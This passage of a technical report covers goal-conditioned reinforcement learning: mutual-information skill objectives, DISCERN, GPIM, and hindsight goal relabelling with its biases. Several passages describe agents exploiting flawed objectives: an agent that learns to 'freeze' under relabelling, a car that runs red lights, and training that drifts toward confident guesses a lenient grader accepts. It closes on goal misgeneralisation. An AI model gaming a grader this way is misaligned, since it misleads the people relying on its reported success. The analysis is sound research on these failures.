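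Using positions as goals instead of separate codes changes which arrangements training is likely to produce. Separate codes start out interchangeable, but a neural network tends to respond similarly to similar numbers, so using positions probably makes orderly arrangements more common. However, the reverse order, with 0 leading to 3 and 1 leading to 2, is just as orderly as the correct one.

*Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) uses this mutual information as the objective for an agent that sets its own goals. It notes that if an agent always reaches its goal, the state it reaches leaves no uncertainty about what the goal was, so H(G|S) = 0. But H(G|S) = 0 does not guarantee that the agent reaches its goal, as the shifting robot shows. The paper's experiments avoided this problem because they combined the method with existing goal-reaching algorithms, whose rewards already compare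 the state with the goal. In one experiment, a real robot learned to open a door from camera images in about five hours.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Goal-Conditioned Policy with Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens without such a comparison. They replaced the codes in DIAYN's objective with goals and trained a discriminator to guess the goal from the state. The agent, a point moving on a plane, did not go to the goals it was given. They explain that the objective makes different goals lead to different states but doesn't keep each goal and its state "semantically consistent". Their evidence is a plot of example paths, and they report no success rate, so poor training may have contributed to the failure.

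### A discriminator that doesn't learn

Choi and colleagues showed that ordinary goal-conditioned learning maximises the same kind of lower bound as DIAYN, but with a discriminator that never changes. The goals are states, and the discriminator is a normal distribution centred on the state the agent has reached:

q(g|s) = N(g; s, w²I)

Here w is a fixed width, and I is the identity matrix, which makes the width the same in every direction. This discriminator always guesses that the goal was the current state, and considers other goals less likely the further away they are. The logarithm of a normal density gives

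log q(g|s) = −‖g − s‖² / 2w² + constant

The reward is therefore the negative squared distance to the goal, apart from scale and a constant. Maximising it means minimising the distance.

The shifting robot misses by 1 on three commands and by 3 when told 3. Its mean squared error is (1 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3, while a robot that obeys has an error of 0. The table also includes the sharing robot, which goes to position 2 when told 3, and a robot that ignores its goal and always goes to position 1. The last column gives the lower bound from the fixed discriminator with w = 1, with its probabilities for the four rooms scaled to sum to 1.

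| Robot | Commands obeyed | Mutual information | Mean squared error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 4 | 1.39 nats | 0 | 0.68 nats |
| Sharing | 3 | 1.04 nats | 0.25 | 0.48 nats |
| Always at position 1 | 1 | 0 nats | 1.5 | −0.22 nats |
| Shifting | 0 | 1.39 nats | 3 | −0.82 nats |

The shifting robot joint ranks first by mutual information but last under the fixed discriminator. As in DIAYN, the gap between the bound and the mutual information comes from the discriminator's imperfect predictions. A discriminator that learns can close this gap by adapting to whatever the robot does, but when the discriminator is fixed, the gap closes only if the robot moves to the goal it was given.

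This is the identity decoder from the start of the report, used as a reward. It breaks the permutation symmetry because its rule for matching states to goals doesn't depend on the policy. Choi and colleagues also tried transforming the state with a learned matrix before the comparison, which again allowed the goals to be rotated and reflected.

### What a fixed comparison costs

Choi and colleagues call the fixed discriminator's bound on mutual information "very loose", but they say its unchanging reward makes goal-reaching stable to learn. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) gives a further reason for that stability. Early in training, all the skills end near the starting point, so a learned discriminator can hardly tell them apart and gives them similar rewards. The policy then changes little, so the discriminator has little to learn from. A reward based on distance, however, favours from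 the first episode any movement towards the goal.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the goals and the distance. With squared distance, a robot that stops just outside the wall of the correct room may earn more reward than one that is inside the room but in the far corner. If the engineer wanted the robot inside the room, squared distance is the wrong choice, but training will still optimize for it.

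Some parts of a state may also be beyond the agent's control. Choi and colleagues built a simulation in which random wind pushed a moving point along some dimensions. With a fixed width, errors in the windy and calm dimensions count equally. They let the discriminator learn a separate width for each dimension, while keeping it centred on the state. In two dimensions, the learned width was 0.368 for the calm dimension and 1.648 for the windy one. In their reward for this example, an error in the calm dimension counts about 4.5 times as much as an equal error in the windy one. With ten dimensions, the agent learned to reach goals in the calm dimension faster than with fixed widths. But if the user cares about the windy dimension, training has given less weight to that part of the command.

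The range of goals matters too. If it is much smaller than the region the agent can reach, the agent learns fewer skills than it could. If it is much larger, many goals are out of reach and their skills become redundant. *Hierarchical Empowerment* keeps the fixed normal distribution but learns the range, which it represents as a box. Training alternates between practising goals in and near the box and resizing it to fit what the agent can reliably reach. With four levels of such policies, each setting goals for the one below, a simulated ant covered an area more than 100 times as large as in earlier work. The method needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, and it assumes that the reachable goals fill a box evenly.

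### DISCERN's learned comparison of images

Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether an agent has reached a goal given as a photograph, so DISCERN learns what to compare. It sets up a game between an imitator and a teacher, in which the teacher sees the imitator's final image and has to pick out the true goal from among four decoys.

In *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, the goals and decoys come from a store of 1,024 images the agent has seen. New images replace old ones during training, so the range of goals can grow as the agent reaches more places.

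To compare two images, DISCERN passes each through the same network, which turns it into a list of 32 numbers, and scales the list to length 1. We'll write e(x) for the resulting vector, or embedding, of image x. The similarity of a final image s and a goal g is the dot product e(s)·e(g), which equals 1 when the vectors are identical and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The teacher's probability for the true goal is

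q(g|s) = exp(5 e(s)·e(g)) / Σ exp(5 e(s)·e(x))

where x runs over all five candidates. Training adjusts the embedding to raise this probability.

Under the mutual information objective, a natural reward for the imitator is log q(g|s). DISCERN uses max(0, e(s)·e(g)) instead. This reward lies between 0 and 1 and is less noisy, because it doesn't depend on which decoys were sampled.

### Why no image matches another better than itself

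For two vectors u and v of length 1,

u·v = 1 − ½‖u − v‖²

The dot product therefore never exceeds 1, and equals 1 only when u and v are the same. The formula also connects DISCERN to the fixed discriminator. Multiplying the dot product by 5 gives a constant minus 2.5 times the squared distance, as in the log density of a normal distribution centred on e(s) with w² = 0.2. DISCERN learns the embedding but uses a fixed rule to compare embeddings.

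Suppose the candidates are images of the four rooms, and the robot drives to room B when shown room A. The teacher then receives an image of B. B matches itself with a score of 1 whatever the embedding has learned, and A can't score higher, so the teacher gives the true goal, A, a probability of at most one half. If the robot drives to the room it is shown, that probability can reach 99.6 per cent when the embedding spreads the four rooms as far apart as possible. If the robot shifts every goal to a different room, the teacher's best average score is the same as guessing at random, so training can no longer make up for a shuffled policy by shuffling the discriminator.

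The argument depends on both the shared embedding and the unit length. If goals and states had separate embeddings, training could assign room A's goal vector to images of room B, and the permutation symmetry would return. If vectors could have any length, a vector might have a larger dot product with a longer vector than with itself. For example, (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with itself but 3 with (3, 0).

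The states the robot reaches must also be possible goals. Otherwise, the robot could stop at four different spots in the corridor, and the embedding could give each spot the vector of a different room. The teacher would then identify every goal even though the robot never entered a room. DISCERN makes this failure harder by adding images from the agent's experience to its store of goals, so the corridor spots eventually appear as candidates. But any particular image is among the four decoys in only about 0.4 per cent of episodes, so rare confusions barely affect the teacher's performance.

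### Fish, poles and horizons

The embedding can also give two different images the same vector. If it does this for rooms A and B, a robot that goes to B when the goal is A, and to A when the goal is B, earns the full reward of 1 both times. The teacher does worse because it can't tell A from B, so training pushes their vectors apart once the robot starts reaching the right room. Training doesn't do this for features that the agent never learns to control, since they don't help the teacher identify the goal.

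In the Atari game Seaquest, DISCERN learned to move its submarine to the position shown in the goal image while ignoring the fish, which the player doesn't directly control. It reached a large fraction of goals in both Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, where the character's distance from the goal position had to be within 10 per cent of the playable area in each direction. Three alternatives with the same policy design but different rewards did not reliably reach goals in either game. One used the distance between pixels, another the distance between encodings trained to reconstruct the image, and the third the output of a network trained to tell real matches from false ones.

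A user would probably want the agent to ignore the fish, but the same tendency can make it ignore the main thing the user asked for. In a task where a cart balances a pole, DISCERN matched the position of the cart but not the angle of the pole, so a user who supplied a picture of an upright pole would get a pole at the wrong angle. In another task, DISCERN matched the pose of a robotic finger but not the free-spinning object beside it, which the finger could control only indirectly. In a three-dimensional maze, it reproduced the positions of the wall and the horizon in the goal image, but not the place and viewpoint from which the image was taken.

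Another, simpler explanation for these failures is that balancing a pole is hard. The reconstruction method matched both cart and pole when the pole hung down, but matched neither when it pointed up. The results therefore don't show whether DISCERN's embedding left out the pole's angle or its policy couldn't reach the goal angle. One could separate these explanations by comparing the trained embeddings of images that differ only in the pole's angle.

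### What a goal's representation has to keep

More recent methods try to specify what information an embedding may discard. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) requires the embedding to keep enough information for the best possible goal-reaching policy, a property it calls sufficiency. It represents a goal using estimates of how many steps are needed to reach it, and reports consistent improvements in performance and generalisation across simulated walking and manipulation tasks.

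The distance to a goal does not always determine what the robot should do. If room B is 5 metres to the left and room C is 5 metres to the right, the two goals have the same value V from where the robot stands but require opposite actions. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) uses I(A;G|S,V) to measure the information the goal still provides about the action once the state and the value are known. When B and C are equally likely, this is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The paper proves a general lower bound on this quantity, based on how much the probability of an action varies with the goal. In this example, the bound is 0.5 nats.

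Mutual information objectives can also lose such information when they train the representation of the state. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) proved that two popular objectives can produce representations that lack information needed for the best policy, even under common assumptions. Their experiments in a simulated game with image observations supported the result.

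*DAGR* (2026) observes that recent methods "disagree sharply" on how to shape these embeddings. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) adds that earlier comparisons usually changed both the training procedure and the embedding, so it is hard to tell whether a method that reaches more goals also represents them better.

### GPIM's two policies

DISCERN compares a state with a goal directly, which works when both are images. If the state is a list of joint angles and the goal is a description, they can't go through the same network. Liu and colleagues' method, GPIM (goal-conditioned policy via intrinsic motivation), avoids this comparison by training two policies, which we'll call the code policy and the goal policy.

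1. The software draws a code, say 3. The code policy runs with it and ends in room B. A discriminator learns to guess the code from the state, as in DIAYN.
2. A relabelling function, f, turns the final state into a goal for the goal policy. It might render a picture of the robot in room B or write "blue room".
3. The robot returns to the same starting state. The goal policy receives the picture or description, but not the code.
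4. The goal policy earns the discriminator's reward for code 3, log q(3|s) − log p(3), in each state it reaches.

The discriminator gives code 3 a high probability in room B, so the goal policy learns to go to room B when it receives the picture of room B. The code can be arbitrary because it only links the goal to the reward.

The discriminator learns only from the code policy's states. If it also learned from the goal policy's states, or if the goal policy had its own discriminator, the goal policy could go to room C when given a picture of room B, and the discriminator could learn to reward it for doing so.

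The meaning of each goal comes from f. If f wrongly mapped room B to "green room", the goal policy would learn to go to B when given the goal "green room". For images, Liu and colleagues used the simulator's renderer, which reliably draws the current state. Their "text descriptions" were lists of zeros and ones marking a colour and a shape, rather than free sentences, and a rule produced them from the state. The rule is easy to write for a simulator that stores the colour of every object, but a robot with a camera would first have to recognise the objects.

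### Coloured rooms and moving targets

Liu and colleagues tested GPIM in a grid with four coloured rooms, and the goal policy learned to go to the room whose colour it was given. In a variation, they described three rooms by the bit pairs 10, 00 and 01 during training and then gave the agent the unused pair 11. The agent reached the fourth room, although learning was slower and less stable than when it practised with all four.

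The experiments also compared GPIM with DISCERN, with a reward based on plain distance, and with RIG, which rewards closeness between learned encodings of images. The tasks included moving to a coordinate or a coloured shape, pushing a block, playing Atari games and controlling simulated robots. Over three training runs per method, GPIM ended closer to its goals than the other methods in every task except the simplest, moving to a coordinate, where RIG did well. GPIM can also follow a goal that changes at every step. After practising simple movements, a simulated robot arm traced complex curves not seen in training.

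Better exploration might explain part of GPIM's advantage, since its code policy visits varied places. To control for this, Liu and colleagues gave all the learned methods goals from the same exploration policy in a maze with a wall across the middle. GPIM still did better, and its reward reflected the wall, while the rewards of RIG and DISCERN gave a poor signal.

GPIM can require twice as much interaction with the environment because it trains two policies. It also assumes a fixed starting state, so that the goal policy can reach any state the code policy reaches. With five possible starting states, its performance fell but remained better than DISCERN's. A little randomness in the agent's movements made almost no difference, but when the random component was half the size of a normal action, GPIM could barely complete the task.

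### What GPIM's theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues compare GPIM's objective with that of standard goal-conditioned learning, which they define as

η = I(state reached by the goal policy; goal)

GPIM's goal policy instead maximises

η̂ = I(state reached by the goal policy; code)

Suppose that f is bijective, meaning that every state has its own goal and every goal its own state, and that both the environment and the code policy are deterministic. If the code policy also produces goals with the same frequencies as the user, then η̂ = η. When the frequencies differ, the theorem states

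η̂ − η ≤ 2R√(ε/2)

R is the largest possible value of log p′(g|s) − log p′(g), where p′ describes the user's goals and the states the goal policy reaches for them. ε is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the states of one code to the distribution of all the user's goals.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent does what its goal says, because η is itself a mutual information. A goal policy that always goes one room past the one pictured has η = η̂ = 2 bits, so it satisfies the theorem exactly but never reaches the right room. GPIM's algorithm rules this policy out because its discriminator does not adapt to the goal policy, but neither η nor η̂ includes that condition.

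The bound is also too weak to be useful in the four-room building. If the user asks for each room equally often and each code leads to one room, ε is log 4 = 1.39 nats. R can also be 1.39 nats, so the bound on the gap is 2 × 1.39 × √0.69 = 2.31 nats. Neither η nor η̂ can exceed 1.39 nats, so the gap could never be that large. Nor can η̂ rise by more than the bound, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that such a rise guarantees an improvement in η doesn't apply here.

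Some of GPIM's own tasks don't meet the theorem's assumptions. When the goal is "red square", the state includes the positions of the agent and of three objects. Many states therefore share that description, so f is not bijective. The theorem can't be the reason GPIM worked well on these tasks.

### Any state with the same code will do

The goal policy's reward depends on the code, so the policy can earn it in any state that the discriminator assigns to the same code as the pictured state. If two codes split a grid into top and bottom halves and the goal is a picture of the agent in the top left corner, the policy can earn the full reward anywhere in the top half.

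Liu and colleagues plotted the reward for a simulated archer with three targets and found that it was highest when the arrow landed close to the intended target. A neural network's output often changes gradually, which can produce such peaks. But the discriminator is trained only to separate the codes, so its output may be highest at the place that is easiest to tell apart from those associated with the other codes, even if the picture shows a different place.

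More codes divide the states more finely, which should bring the goal policy closer to its target. Liu and colleagues measured the distance to the goal, divided by a scale factor, for different numbers of codes:

| Task | 5 codes | 10 codes | 50 codes | 100 codes | Continuous codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to a position | 0.296 | 0.152 | 0.137 | 0.132 | 0.122 |
| Pushing a block | 0.535 | 0.321 | 0.199 | 0.193 | 0.182 |
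| Moving a robot arm | 0.376 | 0.320 | 0.257 | 0.162 | 0.149 |

The error falls in every row as the number of codes increases, though for the first two tasks the differences beyond 50 codes are smaller than the reported spread. The paper attributes the trend to practice, since few codes generate few goals to practise on. But fewer codes also make the reward coarser, which would produce the same pattern. One could separate the two explanations by keeping the practice goals from 100 codes and merging the codes into five groups when calculating the reward. If the error then rose towards the five-code figure, the coarse reward would be responsible.

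## What does goal relabelling guarantee, and where does it fail?

A robot that is rewarded only for reaching the room named in its command learns very little while it keeps ending up somewhere else. Goal relabelling lets it learn something from those episodes by storing each one again as if the command had named the room it reached. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presented the best-known version, HER. The paper compares this to a hockey player who misses the net on the right and learns that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

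### One failed episode, stored twice

Suppose the command is "room B" and the robot makes two moves, first to the doorway of room C and then inside. HER's usual reward is −1 for each move that leaves the goal unmet and 0 for a move that meets it. The software stores both moves with the original command, then stores copies with "room C" as the goal and recalculates their rewards.

| Move | Stored goal | Reward |
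|---|---|---|
| Start to doorway of C | Room B | −1 |
| Doorway of C to room C | Room B | −1 |
| Start to doorway of C | Room C | −1 |
| Doorway of C to room C | Room C | 0 |

Both versions have the same positions and moves, and differ only in the goal and the reward. The learning algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions the current policy would not have chosen. Swapping the goal is legitimate because the command affected which moves the robot chose, but not what happened when it made them.

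Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested this on a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has to produce a randomly chosen pattern. A standard algorithm solved the task with up to 13 bits, and adding HER raised that to 50. Fifty bits can form about 10¹⁵ patterns, so an agent would practically never hit the target by accident. The researchers also trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects with a reward only for success, and the trained policies worked on a physical arm.

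### What makes the new goal true

HER needs a labelling rule, ℓ, which turns a state into a goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues require every state to fulfil the goal that the rule gives it. In terms of the meaning map m,

s ∈ m(ℓ(s)) for every state s

For the robot arm, the goal is a position for the object, and the rule returns the object's current position. For the building, the rule returns the room the agent is in.

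Unlike distinguishability, this condition ties goals to outcomes. The shifting robot, for example, always goes one room too far. After one episode on each command, HER has stored the route to B as a success for "room B" and the route to C as a failure for "room B". The other three commands also have one success and one failure each. The robot failed all four commands, yet the stored data contain a correct demonstration of each. A learned discriminator would have given the same four episodes a perfect score.

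Relabelling helps the sharing robot less, because that robot goes to room C on both command C and command D. None of its episodes ends in room D, so the data contain no examples of success on command D.

Blier and Ollivier proved in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that HER is unbiased in all deterministic environments, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. Unbiased here means that HER's updates settle at the correct values.

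DISCERN, which learns how to compare images, also uses relabelling. With a set probability, it replaces the goal image with one from the last few steps of the episode. According to *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, it then sets the reward to 1 instead of recalculating it as HER does. The relabelled pairs train both the policy and the embedding, and they encourage the embedding to give similar vectors to images taken close together in time. That is reasonable for a submarine drifting across a screen, but it may be less suitable for a gripper that has just dropped a cup, where two neighbouring images show a success and a failure.

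### A labeller that learns from the policy

Latent codes have no fixed labelling rule, because nobody has said which code room B should get. Choi and colleagues' method, posterior HER, instead samples a new code from the discriminator's distribution q(z|s), where s is the final state of the episode, and trains the policy as if the episode had used that code. The discriminator still trains on the original codes.

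If the discriminator is the fixed normal distribution that reproduces ordinary goal-reaching, the sampled goal is the final state plus some noise, which is close to what HER does. A learned discriminator gets its labels from the policy. Suppose the engineer listed code 1 as "room A", but the robot goes to room B under it. The discriminator has learned to associate room B with code 1, so an episode that ends in B keeps code 1. If the robot strays into room C under code 1, relabelling changes the episode's code to 2, which usually leads to C. Training therefore makes the robot more reliable at going to the wrong rooms. Shuffling the codes in both the policy and the discriminator shuffles the relabelled codes in the same way, so the permutation argument still applies.

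Choi and colleagues compared DIAYN with and without posterior HER on three simulated bodies. The table shows their results for the smallest and largest numbers of codes. As before, accuracy means the discriminator's accuracy, and error means the squared error in velocity.

| Body and number of codes | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, relabelled | Error, plain | Error, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
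| Half-cheetah, 10 | 0.963 | 0.934 | 0.800 | 1.424 |
| Half-cheetah, 1,000 | 0.176 | 0.361 | 1.156 | 0.510 |
| Ant, 10 | 0.806 | 0.889 | 0.529 | 0.486 |
| Ant, 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.028 | 0.434 | 0.322 |
| Humanoid, 10 | 0.922 | 0.953 | 0.523 | 0.312 |
| Humanoid, 1,000 | 0.101 | 0.762 | 0.325 | 1.569 |

Choi and colleagues tested relabelling with posterior HER on 15 combinations of body and number of codes. It raised the discriminator's accuracy in 13 of them but reduced the error in reaching the goal in only 6. On the half-cheetah with 1,000 codes, both measures improved. On the humanoid with 1,000 codes, the discriminator became far better at recognising the code, while the error grew almost fivefold. The paper concludes that posterior HER can improve goal reaching as well as accuracy. This is true for some combinations, but accuracy improved much more consistently.

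As with plain DIAYN, some of these differences may be noise, and a robot that barely moves can have a low error. With relabelling, the humanoid may have learned to move but not to match the targets.

### Credit for a lucky outcome

A correct labelling rule guarantees that a stored success really happened. It doesn't guarantee that the same actions would succeed again.

Suppose the robot can take one of two actions to reach its goal. The sure action always works and the risky one works half the time. The robot tries each 100 times, which gives 100 successes from the sure action and 50 from the risky one. If training now imitates the successes, the robot picks the risky action in 50 out of 150 cases, or a third of the time. Its success rate is

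⅔ × 100% + ⅓ × 50% = 83%

This is better than the 75 per cent it started with, but always taking the sure action would give 100 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the successes would see 150 episodes in which the chosen action worked.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calculated how much one round of this can achieve. For a single decision, the relative gain is the standard deviation of the actions' success rates divided by their mean, all squared. Here that is (0.25/0.75)² = 1/9, so the success rate rises from 75 to 83 per cent. With several decisions in a row, the gain from any state is at least this large, so exact imitation of successes never makes the policy worse. But if the actions succeed at similar rates, almost nothing changes. In Russo's example, where one action works 49.5 per cent of the time and the other 50.5 per cent, one round raises the success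 rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent, a hundredth of the possible improvement.

Repeating the process helps if the robot collects new episodes with the improved policy each time. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that under fairly general conditions the success rate converges to the best achievable with the actions that the first policy sometimes takes. Their formula for a single decision gives these figures for the sure and risky actions:

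| Rounds of imitation | Risky action chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 33% | 83% |
| 2 | 20% | 90% |
| 3 | 11% | 94% |
| 4 | 6% | 97% |

By the same formula, the robot needs about 110 rounds before it picks the better of Russo's two nearly equal actions 90 per cent of the time.

Goal relabelling can fail when the environment is random. Russo notes that a policy trained on successes imitates the actions but "cannot re-create the luck" that helped them succeed. When a language model writes text, each chosen token is added to the end, so the environment adds no randomness. An agent that sends commands to a website or another program does face randomness, because the same command may work one day and fail the next.

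### When several commands share their data

Brun and Sun's result applies to one fixed goal. With relabelling, an episode collected under one command can become training data for another, and repeating the process can then make the policy worse.

Suppose the robot can take a fast route or a slow route. The fast route ends in room B 70 per cent of the time, and the other 30 per cent of the time the robot skids into room D. The slow route ends in room D 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise the robot stalls in the corridor. The best policy takes the fast route on command B and the slow route on command D. Suppose the robot starts with this policy, receives both commands equally often, and then learns to imitate every episode as if the command had been the place where the episode ended.

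The robot takes each route in 100 of 200 episodes. Of these, 30 on the fast route and 40 on the slow one end in room D. So after one round, the robot takes the fast route 30 times out of 70 when given command D. It now uses the fast route more often overall, which adds more lucky skids to the data for room D.

| Rounds | Fast route on command D | Success on command D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% |
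| 1 | 43% | 36% |
| 2 | 65% | 33% |
| 3 | 78% | 32% |
| 4 | 86% | 31% |

Eventually the robot takes the fast route on both commands, and success on command D settles at 30 per cent. It started with the best possible policy and ended up ignoring its command, although every label was correct.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, explain this by splitting each round into two steps. The first averages the policies for all the commands, because the stored data mix their episodes. The second shifts that average towards actions that reach the commanded goal. The second step always helps, but the first can do more harm than the second repairs. They prove that repeated rounds can make a policy worse each time, even with unlimited data. The averaging does harm when different commands call for different actions in the same states. It does no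 harm if the commands take the agent through different states, and it can even help if they call for similar actions.

Their correction also trains a model of the average policy, π_avg, and then sets

new policy ∝ (relabelled policy / π_avg) × old policy

In the example, the old policy never takes the fast route on command D, so the new one doesn't either, and success stays at 40 per cent. The proof that this method converges to a nearly optimal policy also requires discarding episodes that the policy for the new goal would have been much more or less likely to produce than the policy that produced them. Eysenbach and colleagues left this filtering out of their experiments because they found it unnecessary in practice.

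They tested the correction on a small navigation task with two goals, one of which the agent received nine times as often as the other. Ordinary relabelled imitation never learned the best route to the rarer goal, while the corrected version learned near-optimal routes to both. On an existing set of goal-reaching tasks, the correction's median gain was only 3 per cent. The median gain rose to 149 per cent when they skewed the distribution of actions in those tasks, and to 62 per cent when they skewed the distribution of goals. They suggest that existing benchmarks may be "accidentally easy" because their data are close to evenly spread. Users' commands will often be spread less evenly.

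### Missing failures in HER's estimates

HER estimates the value of each action for each goal rather than simply imitating successes. It also keeps the episodes with their original goals, including the failures. But most of its data are copies relabelled with new goals, and those copies systematically leave out failures.

Suppose a short route to room C crosses a patch of loose floor, where the robot gets stuck half the time. A longer route takes four more steps and always works. If each step of delay reduces the value of arriving by 10 per cent, the long route is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.66 of a guaranteed arrival by the short route. The short route is worth only 0.5 because of the risk of getting stuck, so the robot should take the long one.

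Suppose the robot now tries the short route 100 times on the command "room C", and the software makes eight copies of each episode with the final position as the goal. The original episodes contain 50 successes and 50 failures. Copying the successes adds 400 more successes for "room C". The copies of the failures have the loose floor as their goal, so they add no failures for "room C". Of the 500 records for that goal, 450 are now successes, so the short route appears to work 90 per cent of the time and the robot chooses it.

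Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022) call this survivorship bias in *USHER*. They note that if goals are points in a continuous space, an episode almost never ends exactly at the commanded goal, so in theory the estimate for that exact goal can still be right. In practice, a neural network generalises from nearby goals and can pick up the bias from them.

They tested HER in several environments where chance matters. In one, a grid had a short path past a square with a 75 per cent chance of disabling the robot. The robot trained with HER took the short path, while one trained without relabelling took the longer, safe one. In another test, a simulated car trained with HER drove through red lights. A third environment, designed by Blier and Ollivier, has a "freeze" action that moves the agent to a random place and holds it there for the rest of the episode. The agent trained with HER learned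 to freeze every time, because relabelling made wherever it landed the new goal, so in the relabelled data freezing always reached the goal at once.

The USHER correction gives a success less weight if luck made it more likely. The robot has a 50 per cent chance of reaching room C before it steps onto the loose floor and a 100 per cent chance once it has crossed safely, so the weight for that step is roughly 50/100, or one half. Lower weights alone wouldn't bring back the missing failures, so USHER also pairs some steps with random goals and gives more weight to steps that made the goal less likely.

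USHER learned to avoid the risky square, wait at the red light and stop freezing. A simulated robot that had to throw a ball when there might be wind succeeded 75 per cent of the time with USHER and 55 per cent with HER. On simulated arm tasks without randomness, the two did equally well. A physical wheeled robot whose shortest path was blocked reached 6 out of 10 goals with USHER and 4 out of 10 with HER, but ten trials each are too few to show a difference. In simulation, it reached nearly 100 per cent of goals with USHER and about 50 per cent with HER.

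The proof that USHER removes the bias assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. It also assumes that the weights are not limited, but unlimited weights can be very large and make learning noisy. Schramm and colleagues got the best performance by limiting the weights to between about 0.77 and 1.3, which corrects the bias only partly. USHER also needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations as HER.

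Earlier corrections had other limits. One only changes the relative weight of original and relabelled goals, according to Schramm and colleagues. They believe the derivation of another is wrong because it assumes that the next state doesn't depend on the relabelled goal, even though the software chose that goal from what happened next. Blier and Ollivier's methods are unbiased without using HER, but their estimates are noisier.

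### Labels that are wrong or leave something out

The labelling rule is simple if a simulator stores the position of every object. If goals are sentences, a vision or language model may have to describe what the agent did, and the description will sometimes be wrong.

The effect of a wrong label depends on how the method determines whether the episode succeeded. HER calculates the reward with a function that can be separate from the labelling rule. If a camera model labels an episode "room B" but the reward function uses a position sensor that shows the robot in room C, HER correctly stores the episode as a failure to reach B. A false success can arise only if the same model determines both the label and whether the episode succeeded, or if the method assumes success, as DISCERN and methods that imitate relabelled episodes do.

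Suppose the model always swaps the labels for rooms B and C, and there is no separate check. The robot then learns to go to the wrong room on both commands, but the training records show perfect success.

Even occasional errors can make most of the labels for a rare outcome wrong. Suppose the model labels the room correctly 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Early in training, the robot ends in room A in 97 per cent of episodes and in each of the others in 1 per cent. Out of 10,000 episodes, 100 end in room B, and 90 of these are labelled "room B". But 9,700 end in room A, and about 323 of those get the same label. Only 21 per cent of the episodes labelled "room B" ended there, so a policy that imitates them goes to room A about 77 per cent of the time. A method that compares routes by how often each is labelled "room B" does better, because the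 route to B gets that label 90 per cent of the time and the route to A only 3 per cent.

Language model training often relies on a judgement of this kind. Russo describes methods that collect a model's outputs, keep those that lead to a correct answer or get a good rating, and train the model on them. The guarantee that this can't make the model worse applies only to success as the grader measures it. Suppose a model uses two approaches equally often. Careful answers are right 60 per cent of the time, and the grader accepts all the right ones and rejects the rest. Confident guesses are right 30 per cent of the time, but the grader accepts 80 per cent of them. After one round, the share of accepted answers rises from 70 to 71 per cent, while the share of right answers falls from 45 to 43 per cent. With more rounds, the two shares approach 80 and 30 per cent.

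A label can also be true but leave out what matters. If an assistant is asked to book a flight for Tuesday and books one for Wednesday, the episode is a correct example of "book a flight for Wednesday". If the labeller writes only "book a flight", training on that label doesn't teach the assistant to book the requested day.

In the extreme case, a labeller could write "the agent did something" for every episode. That label would meet HER's condition in every state but teach the agent nothing. A useful labelling rule must describe outcomes correctly and also distinguish between them. If the building's labeller only writes "east room" or "west room", each label carries at most 1 bit, and an agent can't learn from these labels how to follow four separate commands.

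A designer doesn't have to accept every label. Eysenbach and colleagues considered whether every state should count as a success for some task, or whether some states should count as failures for every task. In their experiment, marking some states as failures hurt when data were scarce and helped when data were plentiful. Discarding doubtful labels may involve a similar trade-off.

### Commands that hindsight never produces

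Relabelling only uses goals the agent has already achieved, but users may ask for something it has never done. For the sharing robot, relabelling can't produce a success for room D until an episode happens to end there. Brun and Sun's theorem has the same limit, because an action that the first policy never takes keeps a probability of zero in every later round.

A neural network can sometimes bridge this gap by generalising. In the 50-bit task, the agent can practise only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns, but flipping a bit works the same way in all of them.

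Lifting an object is harder. Andrychowicz and colleagues wanted their simulated arm to pick up a box and hold it at a point in the air. An arm that never grasps the box only moves it around the table, so all its relabelled goals are on the table too. At first, the researchers couldn't train this task without starting half of the episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found this unnecessary if some of the commanded goals were on the table and others in the air, perhaps because the table goals gave the arm something it could learn first.

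Relabelling can also produce goals that don't suit the episode in which the agent practises them. In HER, the new goal always exists in the scene, because the agent reached it there, but GPIM's goal policy practises in a reset environment. Liu and colleagues point out that the goal might be "reaching red square" in a scene that has none. The goal policy still gets a reward from the discriminator, so it could learn to link the words "red square" with some other feature of the scene, such as the place where the square used to be. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues relabel the environment as well as the goal, so that the target exists when the goal policy practises.

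A user can create the same mismatch by asking for a red square where there isn't one. No behaviour fulfils that command, so the meaning map assigns it an empty set unless someone decides what the agent should do instead, such as stop and report that the target is missing. HER's relabelled data cannot teach that response because it includes only goals that the agent reached, never impossible ones.

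## How do these mismatches appear in trained agents, and how can they be told apart?

If a robot goes to room B when its command names something in room C, its training objective may have allowed this behaviour. Or the objective may have been right, and the robot learned a rule that worked in every training situation but fails here. The two faults can produce the same behaviour, but they need different repairs. An engineer has to replace a faulty objective, but can often correct a wrong rule by adding training situations in which it fails.

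### Scoring the mistake

In a specification failure, the training objective gives the wrong behaviour a high score. For example, mutual information gives a high score to the shifting robot, which always goes one room too far. In goal misgeneralisation, the objective was correct on the training data, but the agent learned a different goal that matches the objective on that data but not elsewhere. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) draws the same distinction and adds that both faults can occur in one system.

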